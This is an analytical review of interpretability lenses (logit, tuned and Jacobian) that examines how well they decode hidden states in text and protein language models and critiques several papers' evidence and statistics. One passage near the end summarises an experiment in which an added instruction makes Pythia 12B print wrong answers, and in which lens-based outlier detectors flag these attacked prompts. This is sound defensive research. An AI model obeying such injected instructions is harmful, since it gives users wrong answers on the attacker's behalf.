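Trimigno and colleagues measured the KL divergence of full-rank translators (those with an unrestricted matrix) on 18.66 million held-out SlimPajama tokens. They tested three model families: OLMo 2 (1 to 32 billion parameters), Qwen2.5 (1.5 to 32 billion) and Gemma 2 (2 to 27 billion). Judging by the scales of their plots, the divergence stays below roughly 1.2 for the Qwen2.5 models and 1.4 for the largest model of each family, even at the worst layer.

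The plots do not label the unit of these values, and their meaning depends on it. If the unit is nats per token, a divergence of 1.4 corresponds to a perplexity about four times the model's, assuming that the model's probabilities match the text. However, Belrose and colleagues give one of their KL results in bits per byte. A token of English text is about four bytes long, so 1.4 bits per byte would be 5.6 bits per token, or a perplexity almost 50 times the model's. Bits per byte seems more plausible for the first layers, because Lombardo and colleagues' maps so rarely predicted the top token there in models of the same families. Agreement is much higher in deeper layers, and in the second half of the network it exceeds 80% even for translators transferred unchanged to chat versions of the largest models.

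The KL divergence sometimes rises from one layer to the next. Lopardo and colleagues trained translators to compare models with tied and untied embeddings. In Pythia-2.8B (untied) and GPT-Neo-2.7B (tied), the divergence rose sharply in the first layers and then fell smoothly to the end. In Qwen3-4B (tied) and Qwen3-8B (untied), it rose again in the final layers.

The gap between the translated predictions and the model's output can widen near the last layers, even though the model is closer to finishing its computation, because a layer doesn't necessarily make the output easier to read with an affine map. A layer may reorganise the hidden state in a way that only the next layer undoes. Imperfect training is another possible cause. For example, if the last layers have unusually large hidden states, one learning rate may not suit all depths. A second training run with different settings would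 help to tell these explanations apart.

Lopardo and colleagues compared tied and untied models in three pairs: two Qwen3 models, Pythia and GPT-Neo models, and two versions of OLMo-1B. In each pair, the tied model had a higher KL divergence in the early layers. The gap between the Qwen3 models lasted through layer 10, where the curves began to converge. The researchers infer that early hidden states in tied models are harder to align with the output. The Qwen3 models also differ in size, and the Pythia and GPT-Neo models come from different training projects, so neither pair isolates the effect of tying. The OLMo comparison is closer to a controlled one.

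*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares the tuned lens with the logit lens and the Jacobian lens on a commercial model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. It measures KL divergence, top-1 agreement and entropy (how widely a prediction spreads its probability). The tuned lens predicted the model's output best at every depth. The Jacobian lens predicted it worst, with a higher KL divergence than even the logit lens through most of the network.

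The tuned lens ranks first almost entirely because of how it is defined. The logit lens is a translator that changes nothing, and the Jacobian lens is a translator whose A is the average Jacobian and whose b is zero, so a translator that minimises the KL divergence cannot do worse than either on text like its training text. The result confirms that the training succeeded, but it is weak evidence about what the layers contain, especially since the advantage in the early layers came from the bias vector alone. The Jacobian lens's last place does not count against it, because it is meant to find concepts that the model could put into words later, which need not include the next token.

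### Protein models

Tuned lenses also work on protein language models, which process chains of amino acids instead of text. Each amino acid is a token, so the vocabulary has about 20 tokens. Siji and colleagues trained translators for seven families of these models on 435,458 protein sequences. They followed the 2023 recipe but trained the translators for wider models longer, for up to 750 steps. Some of the models predict the next amino acid. Others predict hidden amino acids from those on both sides, and for these the researchers trained and scored the translators only at the hidden positions.

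The KL divergence generally fell with depth in all the families, but in many models it stayed level or fell slightly at first and dropped clearly only in the later layers. Top-1 agreement was often fairly high from the early layers on. In the larger versions of ESM2, agreement rose most in the final layers. Siji and colleagues conclude that the top prediction is often fixed well before the last layer, and that the remaining layers mainly adjust the model's confidence.

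High agreement at early layers is less impressive with a vocabulary of 20 tokens than with one of 100,000, because random guessing would match the model at 5% of positions. If a model often predicts a common amino acid when it is unsure, always guessing that amino acid would match it even more often. The paper's curves also come from only 40 proteins, while the text studies used millions of tokens, so small differences between models mean little.

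In the same paper, Siji and colleagues also tested how well the prediction at each layer could estimate the effects of mutations, using laboratory measurements from 217 experiments for comparison. They used the models' own output heads for this test, without translators. The estimates improved only slightly over the first half of ESM2's layers. In the larger versions of ESM2, performance was strong by the middle layers and gained little towards the end. In ESM3, a model of both sequence and structure, performance was nearly flat over the first 60% of the layers. Because there were no translators, a flat stretch could mean that the layers add nothing useful or that the output head cannot yet decode what they add.

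### A case where the lens made no difference

A better fit to the model's output does not necessarily change a study's conclusions. *Surrogate Fidelity* examines whether researchers can use one language model to explain another's answers. On BoolQ's true-or-false questions, it measures the log-odds at each layer, which are the log-probability of "true" minus that of "false". It then computes the squared correlation between two models' log-odds across many prompts, and does the same for the change in log-odds caused by deleting a sentence from the prompt.

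The logit lens approximated the final output poorly in all five models (four Qwen2.5 and one Llama). Its median KL divergence from that output fell below 0.1 nats only in the last one to three layers. Yet replacing it with a tuned lens had no apparent effect on these correlations in the exploratory check described earlier, which used 100 held-out prompts.

The choice of measure probably explains part of this. A correlation does not change if every value is increased by the same amount or multiplied by the same positive number. If we ignore the normalisation, a bias vector adds the same amount to the log-odds for every prompt, so it can reduce the KL divergence by several bits without changing the correlation. Similarly, the offset of the lens in the table above changes the probabilities in both contexts but not the difference between their log-odds. The logit lens may therefore be good enough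 for a study that compares prompts within one layer, but a study that reports probabilities or follows them from layer to layer needs the correction.

### What a falling curve shows

If the KL divergence falls with depth, the model's output is becoming easier to recover from the hidden state with an affine map and the unembedding. This is a property of the layers, and some evidence for it does not depend on translators. Belrose and colleagues compared each layer's update in Pythia 6.9B with the gradient of the loss, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. At every layer, the update pointed at least slightly against the gradient in 95% or more of cases. The cosine similarities were small, never above 0.05 in magnitude, but for random vectors with as many dimensions, the similarity fell below −0.0006 only 5% of the time. Each layer therefore tends to move the hidden state slightly towards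 a better prediction.

A hidden state can fully determine the model's prediction even when a translator can't read it, so the curve doesn't show when the prediction is settled. Suppose two coordinates are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the model's next token is "yes" if they have the same sign and "no" otherwise. No affine map can separate the two cases, because "yes" belongs to two opposite corners of a square and "no" to the other two. The best translator gives each token probability 1/2, which matches the token-frequency floor and has a KL divergence of 1 bit. Once a later layer writes the product of the two coordinates into the hidden state, the divergence can fall almost to zero, even though the earlier hidden state already determined the answer.

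A translator can also predict the model's output before the model has computed it. If a middle layer represents the topic of a question, and questions on that topic usually have the same answer, the translator can learn to give that answer directly, even though the model may still need its later layers to compute it. On an unusual question, those layers may produce a different answer, and the translator's prediction won't match the model's output.

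Averaging also hides how individual predictions change across layers. If a different tenth of the positions in a ten-layer model dropped from 5 bits of divergence to zero at each layer, the average would fall by half a bit per layer, even though no single prediction changed gradually. The conclusion that the top amino acid is often fixed early needs the same caution, because 60% average agreement at two layers does not establish that the lens agrees with the model on the same positions at both.

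Belrose and colleagues avoid the averaging problem by measuring each input's prediction depth, the layer after which the lens's top prediction no longer changes. Using 143 saved versions of Pythia 12B, they compared this depth with the point in training after which the model's own top answer to the same question stopped changing. Questions that the model learned late tended to have a greater prediction depth. With the tuned lens, the rank correlation was positive on all 11 reported tasks, from 0.16 to 0.66, so prediction depth reflects something about how hard a question is for the model.

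The correlation between how late an example is learned and how deep in the network its prediction settles also depends on the lens. The tuned lens gave the stronger correlation on 8 of the 11 tasks. On QQP, where the model judges whether two questions mean the same thing, the correlation was 0.585 with the tuned lens and −0.340 with the logit lens. For the same model and questions, predictions on late-learned questions tended to settle at later layers with the tuned lens and at earlier layers with the logit lens.

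## Does the improvement come from the translator's bias vector or from its matrix?

A translator can improve on the logit lens by adding the bias vector b, multiplying the hidden state by the matrix A, or both. Only the matrix can correct a difference in basis, so each part's share of the improvement is evidence about why the logit lens fails.

### A lens that learns only a constant

Belrose and colleagues derive the translator in two steps. The first corrects only for a missing offset, by adding a learned constant to the hidden state:

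bias-only lens = Unembed(h + b)

The second step adds the matrix A to correct for representational drift. The published curves compare the logit lens with the full translator, so they show the combined gain from the bias vector and the matrix.

Although b is the same for every input, it still affects the differences between inputs, because normalisation follows the addition. For example, the hidden states (1, 0) and (−1, 0) point in opposite directions, but adding b = (0, 10) gives (1, 10) and (−1, 10), which are only about 11 degrees apart. Normalisation then shrinks both to a standard length, which also shrinks the difference between them.

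With the earlier toy vocabulary of "cat" (1, 0), "dog" (0, 1) and "the" (0, 0), and a standard length of √2, the probability of "cat" changes as follows:

| Probability of "cat" | h = (1, 0) | h = (−1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Without b | 67% | 11% |
| With b = (0, 10) | 18% | 15% |

With b, the lens gives "dog" about two thirds of the probability for both inputs. The matrix is the identity in both rows, so a translator can pass on the whole hidden state and still make nearly the same prediction every time. How much the prediction varies depends on how long b is compared with the variation in Ah across inputs. If A multiplied every coordinate by 10, the two translated states would be (10, 10) and (−10, 10), which are 90 degrees apart, and the prediction would again depend strongly on the input.

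### A near-identity matrix in the first third of the network

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* examines the two parts separately in Claude Sonnet 4.5. If we leave out b and the normalisation, any lens of this type scores each token by taking the dot product of the hidden state with a vector for that token. This vector is the token's output vector u for the logit lens and Aᵀu for the tuned lens. The researchers averaged the cosine similarity of these two vectors over the vocabulary. They also compared the two lenses' predictions on held-out text.

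In roughly the first third of the layers, the average cosine similarity was about 0.9, but the two lenses almost never had the same top token. Removing b from the tuned lens reduced the KL divergence between the two lenses' predictions almost to zero. The researchers conclude that the matrix is effectively the identity in these layers, that the tuned lens's whole advantage over the logit lens comes from b, and that the lens is therefore "ignoring the input".

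The collapse of the KL divergence is better evidence than the cosine similarity that A is close to the identity. If we write A as I + W, where W is the learned change, the collapse means that W makes almost no difference to the predictions once b is removed. The cosine similarity alone would not establish that A is close to the identity, because a cosine of 0.9 is an angle of 26 degrees. If the change W makes to a token's vector is at right angles to that vector, the change is 48% as long as the vector.

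But the last step of the argument does not follow, because an identity matrix passes the entire hidden state to the unembedding. In the earlier example with two contexts, a constant offset alone made a biased lens match the model exactly, and its predictions still depended fully on the context. With A = I, the predictions stop depending on the input only if b is long enough to dominate the hidden state, as in the "cat" and "dog" example. We cannot infer the length of b from cosine similarities between token vectors or from the KL divergence after b is removed.

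### Why training favours the identity

The near-identity matrix could mean that the early layers share a basis with the output and lack only an offset. It could also result from the training recipe, which starts every translator at the identity and uses weight decay to pull it back there, so the matrix stays near the identity unless fitting the data moves it away. According to a comment in an older version of the lens code, this pull is the reason for storing W instead of A. levmckinney checked that version against a newer one in *Reorginize lenses*.

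The gradient shows when the data will do so. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the translated state for one input, which depends on the errors q(v) − p(v). The gradient for b is the average of g, and the gradient for the matrix is the average of g hᵀ. This splits into two parts:

average of g hᵀ = (average g)(average h)ᵀ + covariance of g and h

Once b has removed the average error, the first part of the matrix's gradient is zero, and only the covariance can move the matrix. If an affine map can extract nothing useful from an early layer, and b has grown so long that the hidden state barely affects the prediction, the errors have no linear relation to h. The covariance is then close to zero, and A stays where it started. Because the normalisation divides by the length of the translated state, a long b also shrinks the gradient that reaches the matrix.

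A translator could also suppress an unhelpful hidden state by setting A to zero, but in the residual form this requires W = −I, which has a squared length of 1,600 in the largest GPT-2. A bias vector of length 10 has a squared length of 100. However, b has to be long compared with the variation in the hidden states, so whether its squared length is smaller than that of W depends on the scale of those states.

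If Anthropic's translators had a similar starting point and penalty, a near-identity matrix is thus what one would expect both from a layer that shares the output's basis and from a layer with nothing to read. A third possibility is that the layer holds readable information in a different basis, but training was too short or the penalty too strong for the matrix to find it. The following controls would tell the three apart:

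| Control | Shared basis, missing offset | Nothing for an affine map to read | Readable in another basis, not learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the trained lens the average hidden state instead of h | KL divergence rises | Little change | Little change |
| Train longer from the identity, without weight decay | A stays near the identity | No gain on held-out text | A leaves the identity and the KL divergence falls |
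| Do the same from a random rotation | A moves toward the identity | A stays near the rotation | A moves toward some other matrix |

The first control needs no new training. In the last two, comparing the matrices' effects on real hidden states would be better than comparing their entries, because the data do not constrain A in directions where the hidden states have no component.

Removing b is also an imperfect way to measure its contribution because the matrix W can store a constant too. If the first coordinate of every hidden state is close to 10, an entry of 0.3 in the first column of W adds about 3 to another coordinate for every input, just as b would. Gradient descent even learns the constant mostly through W when the average hidden state m has a large norm, because for the same step size, the update to W shifts the translated average state |m|² times as far as the update to b does.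 The average input embedding in the GPT-Neo thread had a norm of 11, which would make the factor 121.

On Sonnet 4.5, removing b eliminated nearly all of the difference between the lenses, so its matrices can't have held much of the constant. In a model with a longer average state, the same test could credit the matrix with a correction that has nothing to do with the input. Subtracting the average first avoids this:

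Ah + b = A(h − m) + (Am + b)

The second term is everything the translator does to the average state, and the first is everything that varies with the input.

### Early predictions of common words

If the bias vector b supplies most of an early prediction, studies that treat such predictions as the model's own guesses need to be reinterpreted. Gupta and colleagues propose that language models "guess, then refine". In their account, early layers predict common words because they have little context, and later layers replace these with words that fit. They applied the tuned-lens developers' published translators for GPT-2 XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 2-7B and Llama 3-8B to English Wikipedia passages cut off at random points.

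The researchers sorted each vocabulary by how often its tokens occur in Wikipedia. The ten most common tokens make up about a quarter of the text. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, these tokens made up more than 75% of the lens's top predictions, compared with 33% of the model's final predictions. Almost 80% of these early predictions changed by the last layer. The other models showed the same pattern.

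A translator that can extract little information from a layer would produce this pattern whatever the model is doing there, because it would fall back on the average token frequencies and its top token would be a very common one. By contrast, the logit lens has no learned part, and most of its top predictions at the same early layers come from outside the thousand most common tokens. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to its failure to decode early layers. But if the difference between the two lenses lies mainly in b, as in Sonnet 4.5, the preference for common tokens comes from a constant that training fitted to the final outputs, not from the early hidden state.

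They tested in two ways whether the tuned lens is biased toward common tokens. In the first test, they averaged each token's probability over many passages. The tuned lens's averages matched those of the final layer, while the logit lens gave common tokens far too little probability. They conclude that the tuned lens does not put extra probability on common tokens.

A lens that ignored the context would also pass this test. Suppose that the model gives "the" a probability of 90% in a tenth of all contexts and 1% in the rest, and that no other token averages more than 5%. The average for "the" is 9.9%. A lens that always outputs the average distribution also gives it 9.9%, so the averages match. But "the" is the lens's top prediction every time, and the model's only a tenth of the time. Training b produces matching averages, as the measurements of marginal bias showed, but common tokens can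 still be the lens's top prediction much more often than the model's.

For the second test, the researchers retrained the lens on Pythia-6.9B with the contribution of "the" to the loss reduced by a factor of 1,000. They wanted to rule out the possibility that common tokens dominate the predictions only because they dominate the loss. In the early layers, "the" was still the second most frequent top prediction.

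The result is surprising. If every token's term in the KL divergence has a weight w(v), the best constant prediction is proportional to w(v)p(v). "The" makes up 4 to 5% of the text, so with a weight of 1/1,000 its best probability is about 0.005%, too low to be the top prediction. Something other than its own loss term must therefore have kept its score high. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the hidden state, but similarity between output vectors could also explain it. The other nine of the ten most common tokens kept their full weight, and a bias vector that raises their scores will also raise the score of "the" if its output vector resembles theirs. Reducing the weight of all ten tokens together would be a stronger test, and giving the lens an average hidden state would show directly whether the common tokens come from the input.

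Gupta and colleagues also argue that a bias in the lens should appear at every layer, because every translator is trained with the same loss, whereas common tokens dominate only in the early layers. But a translator relies on average token frequencies only to the extent that it can't extract more predictive information from the layer. Deeper layers contain more information that a translator can extract, so their translators default to common tokens less often, even with the same loss.

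The data contain evidence that these translators use the input to some extent. A lens that ignored it would have the same top token at every position, but in Pythia-6.9B about 10% of the first layer's top predictions came from outside the thousand most common tokens. The model's final choice was almost always a different token, so at least some of what passes through the lens is noise. Predictions of common tokens were right more often. If more than 75% of the top predictions are common tokens and about 20% of those match the model's final choice, the lens agrees with the model at 15% of positions or more. Always predicting "the" would probably achieve about 6%, assuming that "the" makes up the same share of the ten most common tokens in the model's predictions as in the text. The first layer's translator therefore seems to extract a little information from the hidden state, perhaps from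 the identity of the current token, in addition to using the average frequencies.

Default predictions also affect conclusions about which words a model predicts early. When the final prediction was a determiner such as "the", it first reached the top rank around layer 5 in Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3-8B, while nouns, verbs and adjectives did so closer to layer 20. Gupta and colleagues infer that function words need less computation. But a lens that predicts "the" when it finds no useful information in the hidden state will be right early whenever the final prediction is "the", even if the model reaches that answer late. Gupta and colleagues repeated the measurement using the last layer at which a token crosses a given rank instead of the first, and found a similar order. The second measure excludes tokens that reach the top briefly and then drop, but it still counts a default prediction that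 stays on top until the model reaches the same answer. One could correct for this by counting only how far a token's probability rises above its average.

### How much of the matrix does a translator need?

Another way to assess the matrix is to restrict it and see how much worse the lens becomes. Usually the restriction is on the rank of W, the number of independent directions in which W can change the hidden state. A rank of zero gives the bias-only lens, and a rank of H, the number of coordinates in the hidden state, gives the full translator.

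Trimigno and colleagues first looked for evidence of low rank in trained translators. Any matrix stretches space by certain factors along perpendicular directions, and these factors are its singular values, σ₁, σ₂ and so on. Two common measures summarise how many of them matter:

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ = σᵢ / Σσⱼ

participation ratio = (Σσᵢ²)² / Σσᵢ⁴

The effective rank and the participation ratio both equal H if all the singular values are the same, and 1 if only one is nonzero. For singular values of 4, 2, 1 and 1, the effective rank is 3.4 and the participation ratio is 1.8. The participation ratio is lower because it gives more weight to the largest values, and under these definitions it can never exceed the effective rank.

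For the translators of four OLMo 2 models, however, Trimigno and colleagues report an effective rank below 3% of H and a participation ratio near half of H. When H is 5,120, the effective rank would be at most about 150 and the participation ratio around 2,560. Under the standard definitions, one matrix can't have both values. The paper may use a different formula, or one value may be for W and the other for A, since adding the identity evens out the singular values.

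A participation ratio of half of H does not indicate low rank, because a large square matrix of independent random numbers, which has no structure, has the same ratio. The researchers also cite the fact that the larger half of the singular values holds most of the energy (the sum of the squares), but that half holds about 89% even in the random matrix. Only the effective rank supports the claim that translators are intrinsically low-rank.

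The better evidence comes from restricted lenses, which replace W with the product of two narrow matrices and so limit its rank to H/32. Each translator's matrix then has 2 × H × H/32 = H²/16 parameters, 93.75% fewer than the full matrix. The paper's counts match this (67.11 million parameters fall to 4.19 million for the smallest OLMo model), although its abstract gives the reduction as over 95%. Averaged over layers, the KL divergence of the restricted lenses differed from that of full translators by 0.12 for OLMo, 0.15 for Qwen and 0.14 for Gemma. The full translators' divergence reached about 1.2 to 1.4 at the worst layers, so the restriction loses some of the fit but preserves most of it.

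The paper's formulas contain no bias vector, so these lenses do not isolate the matrix's contribution. If the mean hidden state has a large norm, one direction of W can supply the missing constant, as in the example with the entry of 0.3. Part of the improvement from a low-rank W may therefore come from reproducing the effect that the bias vector b has in other lenses.

Pettyjohn and colleagues kept the bias vector and varied the rank on the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers and 768 coordinates. They trained each set of translators for 1,000 updates.

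| Maximum rank of W | Matrix parameters, relative to a full translator | KL divergence, mean of all layers | KL divergence, first four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.037 | 1.747 |
| 8 | 2.1% | 0.799 | 1.339 |
| 64 | 16.7% | 0.600 | 1.019 |
| 384 | 100% | 0.539 | 0.926 |

The unrestricted translators had a mean divergence of 0.543, so raising the rank above 384 brought no further improvement. A rank of H/32 is 24 here, and the mean at that rank would fall between 0.755 (rank 16) and 0.696 (rank 32). That is 0.15 to 0.21 above the unrestricted translators. If both papers use the same unit, this difference is close to the gaps that Trimigno and colleagues found in much larger models.

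The top row is the closest available measurement of a bias-only lens, since it limits W to one direction. Raising the limit from 1 direction to 384 cuts the divergence in the first four layers by 47%. Because b already supplies any constant, this gain must come from how the translated state varies with the input. These four layers are the first third of the 12-layer network, the same portion in which the matrix seemed to do nothing in Sonnet 4.5.

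The two results may differ because the smallest GPT-2 has far fewer layers, and its early hidden states may still be close to the embedding of the current token, from which a matrix can learn common word pairs. The difference may also come from training, if the Sonnet translators had fewer updates or stronger regularization toward the identity. In either case, not every early-layer translator has a near-identity matrix. A run at rank zero would show how much of the improvement over the logit lens comes from b alone.

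Pettyjohn and colleagues also tested whether the unrestricted W is itself low-rank, and found that it is not. Its best rank-64 approximation holds only 59% of its energy, though that is more than the 27% expected from a random matrix of the same size. Cutting a trained translator down to rank 64 raised the KL divergence at the last layer by 54%, whereas a translator trained at rank 64 from the start came within 7% of the unrestricted one, a gap smaller than the variation between training runs with different random seeds.

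Training under the restriction therefore finds a different matrix that predicts almost as well. This is possible because two matrices can differ on hidden states that never occur, and in ways that don't affect the output probabilities. Agreement is lower in early layers. The rank-64 and unrestricted translators had the same top token at 89% of positions in the last layer, but at only 57% in the first. The data thus leave much of an early translator's matrix undetermined, so its entries or singular values are weak evidence about the basis that the layer uses.

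## Do the translated predictions show what the model is computing?

A translator can match the model's output by using features that the later layers ignore. Suppose one coordinate of a middle layer, s, is 1 in French text and −1 in English text, and the later layers use it to choose the language of the next word. Another coordinate, t, is 1 if the recent text contains accented letters and −1 if it doesn't, and the later layers ignore it. If s and t agree throughout the training text, a translator that relies on t has the same KL divergence on that text as one that relies on s.

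Weight decay even favours using both s and t. Suppose the translator has to copy the language signal into a third coordinate, which the unembedding uses to choose between French and English words. Any two entries of W for s and t that add up to 1 will work. Entries of 1 for s and 0 for t add 1 to the sum of squares that weight decay penalises, while two entries of ½ add only ½. The resulting lens predicts well until it is applied to French text without accents, where s is 1 and t is −1. The two halves then cancel out and the lens favours neither language, although the model still predicts French.

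A low KL divergence on ordinary text can't rule this out. That requires changing the hidden state and checking whether the lens's and the model's predictions change in similar ways. Belrose and colleagues did this in two experiments.

### Erasing the lens's directions in the model

The first experiment uses a method called causal basis extraction, which finds the directions in the hidden state on which a lens depends most. To erase a direction n (a vector of length 1), the method replaces the hidden state's component along n with the average of that component over the dataset:

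erase(h, n) = h + (average of n·h − n·h) n

If h is (3, 1), n is (1, 0) and the first coordinate averages 2, the result is (2, 1). The influence of n on the lens is the average KL divergence between its predictions before and after the erasure:

influence(n) = average of KL(lens(h) ‖ lens(erase(h, n)))

The experiment then has four steps:

1. Find the direction with the largest influence on the lens.
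2. Find the most influential direction at right angles to all the earlier ones, and repeat.
3. Sort the directions by influence, because the search sometimes finds a stronger direction after a weaker one.
4. Erase each direction from the model's own hidden states, run the remaining layers, and measure how far the final output moves.

The search ran on 131,072 tokens from the Pile. Starting from the translator's singular vectors sped it up, but it is still slow because a complete basis requires one optimisation per coordinate at every layer.

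At layer 18 of 24 in Pythia 410M, a direction's influence on the lens and its influence on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. No direction had a strong influence on the lens and a weak one on the model, which would have been the clearest sign that the lens relies on something the model does not use. The model was more sensitive than the lens, and even the least influential directions changed its output by at least 0.002 bits. This may be partly because the model's later attention layers also use the hidden states at other positions, while the lens does not.

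The test can miss features that nearly always occur together. A translator with entries of ½ and ½ depends on the sum of s and t, so its most influential direction points equally along both. Where s and t are equal, erasing this direction sets both to their averages, so the model loses s as well as t. The direction then strongly influences both the lens and the model, even though half of the lens's signal comes from t, which the model ignores.

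The correlation of 0.89 could also arise simply because the hidden states vary more along some directions than others. Erasing a direction with high variance changes the hidden states a lot, so almost any readout will change too. Ranking the directions by variance alone would show how much of the correlation this explains. Layer 18 is also a fairly easy case, since only six layers separate it from the output.

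### Do the lens and the model react in the same way?

Erasing a direction that both predictions depend on can change them in different ways. For example, it might shift the lens's prediction towards "cat" and the model's towards "dog". The second experiment, on Pythia 160M, therefore measures how similar the two changes are, which Belrose and colleagues call stimulus-response alignment.

At each layer they took the lens's ten most influential directions and replaced the hidden state's components along them with those from a different, randomly chosen input. The new values are realistic, since the model itself produced them. The researchers did this at one position at a time and recorded the change in the lens's prediction (the stimulus) and the change in the model's final output (the response). They compared the two with a kind of cosine similarity for probability distributions:

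similarity = Σ w(v)·Δq(v)·Δp(v) / √(Σ w(v)·Δq(v)² · Σ w(v)·Δp(v)²)

Here Δq(v) is the change in the log-probability that the lens gives token v, and Δp(v) is the corresponding change in the model's output. Each is measured from its own weighted average over the vocabulary. The weight w(v) is the model's original probability for the token, so thousands of rare tokens can't dominate the result. The similarity is therefore a weighted correlation, which ranges from −1 to 1.

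For example, suppose the model originally gives "cat" a probability of ½ and "dog" and "the" ¼ each. After the replacement, the lens's log-probabilities for the three tokens change by 1, −1 and −1, and the model's change by 1, −2 and 0. Both predictions shift toward "cat", but the lens lowers the log-probabilities of the other two tokens equally, while the model lowers only that of "dog". The similarity is 1/√1.5, or about 0.82. It doesn't depend on the size of the changes, so a lens whose log-probabilities changed ten times as much as the model's could still score 1.

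The alignment rose with depth, as expected, since fewer layers remain between the hidden state and the output. It was somewhat higher for the tuned lens than for the logit lens at every layer. However, each lens had its own ten directions, so the two scores come from different interventions. The tuned lens may respond more like the model, or its directions may have effects that are easier to predict. Applying the same replacements to both lenses would distinguish these explanations.

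### Indirect evidence from hard questions and attacks

The depth at which the lens's top answer settles provides evidence without intervening on the model. This prediction depth tended to be greater for questions that Pythia 12B learned late in training, and the correlation was stronger with the tuned lens than with the logit lens on 8 of 11 tasks. The exceptions were MNLI, WinoGrande and RTE, with the largest gap on RTE (0.156 for the tuned lens and 0.347 for the logit lens).

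One would expect these correlations whether or not the lens followed the model's computation. For example, if a question and its correct answer share a rare word, the model probably learns the answer early in training, and a translator can probably predict it from an early layer. Both could happen even if the model's later layers don't use the shared word the way the translator does.

The tuned lens's success at detecting attacks has the same ambiguity. Belrose and colleagues gave Pythia 12B multiple-choice questions with and without an added instruction to print a wrong answer. They recorded the lens's log-probability for each answer at every layer and trained outlier detectors on only the normal prompts. One detector perfectly separated the attacked prompts from the normal ones on five of nine tasks, but a baseline that used a middle layer's hidden states without the lens was also perfect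 on those five. The attack evidently changes the hidden states, and detecting that change doesn't show whether the lens describes what the model does with the added instruction.

### A lens made from causes instead of correlations

The Jacobian lens replaces fitting with a direct measurement of causes. A Jacobian is a matrix of sensitivities. Its entry in row i and column j is the change in coordinate i of the final hidden state per unit change in coordinate j of the middle one, for very small changes. Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, average this matrix over many contexts:

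J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t)

JacobianLens(h) = Unembed(Jh)

The average covers every position t in a text, every position t′ from t onward, and 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each, or about 128,000 tokens in total. The 2023 recipe for translators uses about 500 times as many. In the example with French text, the translator's entries for s and t were ½ and ½, while the Jacobian's are 1 and 0 because a small change in t has no effect on the later layers.

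*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic asked an outside researcher to write, explains why a fitted map might show the model's later thoughts instead of its present ones. When a hidden state represents basketball, the later layers usually go on to compute related things, and a map fitted to their results includes these. The Jacobian measures the effect of a tiny increase in the basketball direction. According to the review, this increase is too small to set off that further processing, so the Jacobian shows only what is already there. The review discusses regression onto the final hidden state, but a translator trained with the KL loss also learns what the later layers usually produce.

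The argument has a gap. A Jacobian includes every later step that responds in proportion to a small change, and some of these steps can turn one concept into another. Averaging removes such a step only to the extent that it differs between contexts. If a representation of Mars nearly always led the model to output "red", the Jacobian lens would also decode that representation as "red".

A tuned-lens translator learns to predict only the next token, while the Jacobian lens also counts effects on later tokens. The review attributes most of the Jacobian lens's measured advantage over the logit lens to counting later tokens, since versions of it limited to a single position beat the logit lens only slightly. Training a translator on the model's outputs at later positions too would show how much of the gap between the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens comes from the choice of target and how much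 from measuring causal effects.

### Searching for unspoken intermediate steps

Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on six sets of prompts. In each set, the model has to compute a known concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. They applied each lens to Claude Sonnet 4.5 at one chosen position and looked for the concept among the top tokens. *R-Lens*, which proposes a modified Jacobian lens, uses similar sets for five of the six types, and the examples below for those five types come from that paper.

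| Prompt set | Example | Unspoken step | Jacobian lens's lead over logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multihop | The colour of the fourth planet from the Sun | Mars | Modest |
| Association | A woman can't shop without strangers pointing and holding up phones | fame | Modest |
| Multilingual | The opposite of "grande", asked in Spanish | small | Substantial |
| Order of operations | (3 + 4) × 2 | seven | Substantial |
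| Poetry | A couplet whose first line ends in "fog" | dog | Substantial |
| Typo | "resturant" | restaurant | Substantial |

A concept counted as recovered if it was among the top k tokens at any layer. The researchers computed the share of concepts recovered for a range of k and summarised the results as the area under the curve, scaled so that a lens that always ranked the concept first would score 1. The tuned lens scored lower than both other lenses, and it recovered almost nothing on association and poetry. In these two sets, the chosen position is a full stop or the end of a line. The next token there has little to do with the concept, so training a lens to predict that token does little to make it show "fame" or "dog".

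On a prompt that requires identifying Mars and then its colour, the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens showed "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers but meaningless fragments below layer 58 (the researchers number the layers from 0 to 100). The tuned lens showed "red" from layer 38 onward. "Mars" also appeared in its predictions at some layers, but at lower ranks. Gurnee and colleagues think the translator uses early signals to predict what type of word comes next, then outputs the most likely word of that type.

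The early "red" could also be correct if the model already has the answer at layer 38 and the answer appears only later in the Jacobian lens. There is some evidence against this from intervention. The reviewer notes that exchanging the intermediate concept in the middle layers changed Sonnet 4.5's answers more effectively than exchanging the answer itself, which suggests that the model had not yet computed the answer there. The reviewer found the reverse on multihop questions with Qwen 3.6 27B, but attributes this to questions that were too easy, with pairs such as France and Paris that may be closely related in the model's coordinates. Erasing the tuned lens's direction for "red" at layer 38 would be a more direct test.

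### Do the lenses' vectors control the answer?

Gurnee and colleagues also tested the vectors that the lenses use to score each token. They erased the hidden state's component along the vector for the intermediate concept and measured how much the model's output changed, using KL divergence. On the multihop prompts, erasing the component along the Jacobian lens's vector changed the output about twice as much as erasing the component along the logit lens's or the tuned lens's vector.

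The size of such a change can be misleading, because they set the component to zero, whereas causal basis extraction sets it to its average. If the hidden states have a large constant component along the vector, removing it can disturb the model whatever the vector represents. Their other test avoids this problem. They measured how much of the hidden state lay along the vector for each of two concepts, swapped the two amounts, and counted how often the model's top answer became the one implied by the new concept. A general disturbance would rarely produce that particular answer. The swap succeeded substantially more often with the Jacobian lens than with either of the other two lenses, in models of three sizes.

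Tests on smaller models also provide evidence that a lens can predict better without giving better control. In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) tested four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3 8B, with 210 open-ended prompts such as the start of a haiku. They raised a lens's score for one of ten topics, such as coffee, chess or snow, and converted the edited scores back into a hidden state with an approximate inverse of the lens. They counted an edit as successful if the model's text then mentioned the topic. For edits of comparable size, the logit lens generally beat every other method, including the tuned lens.

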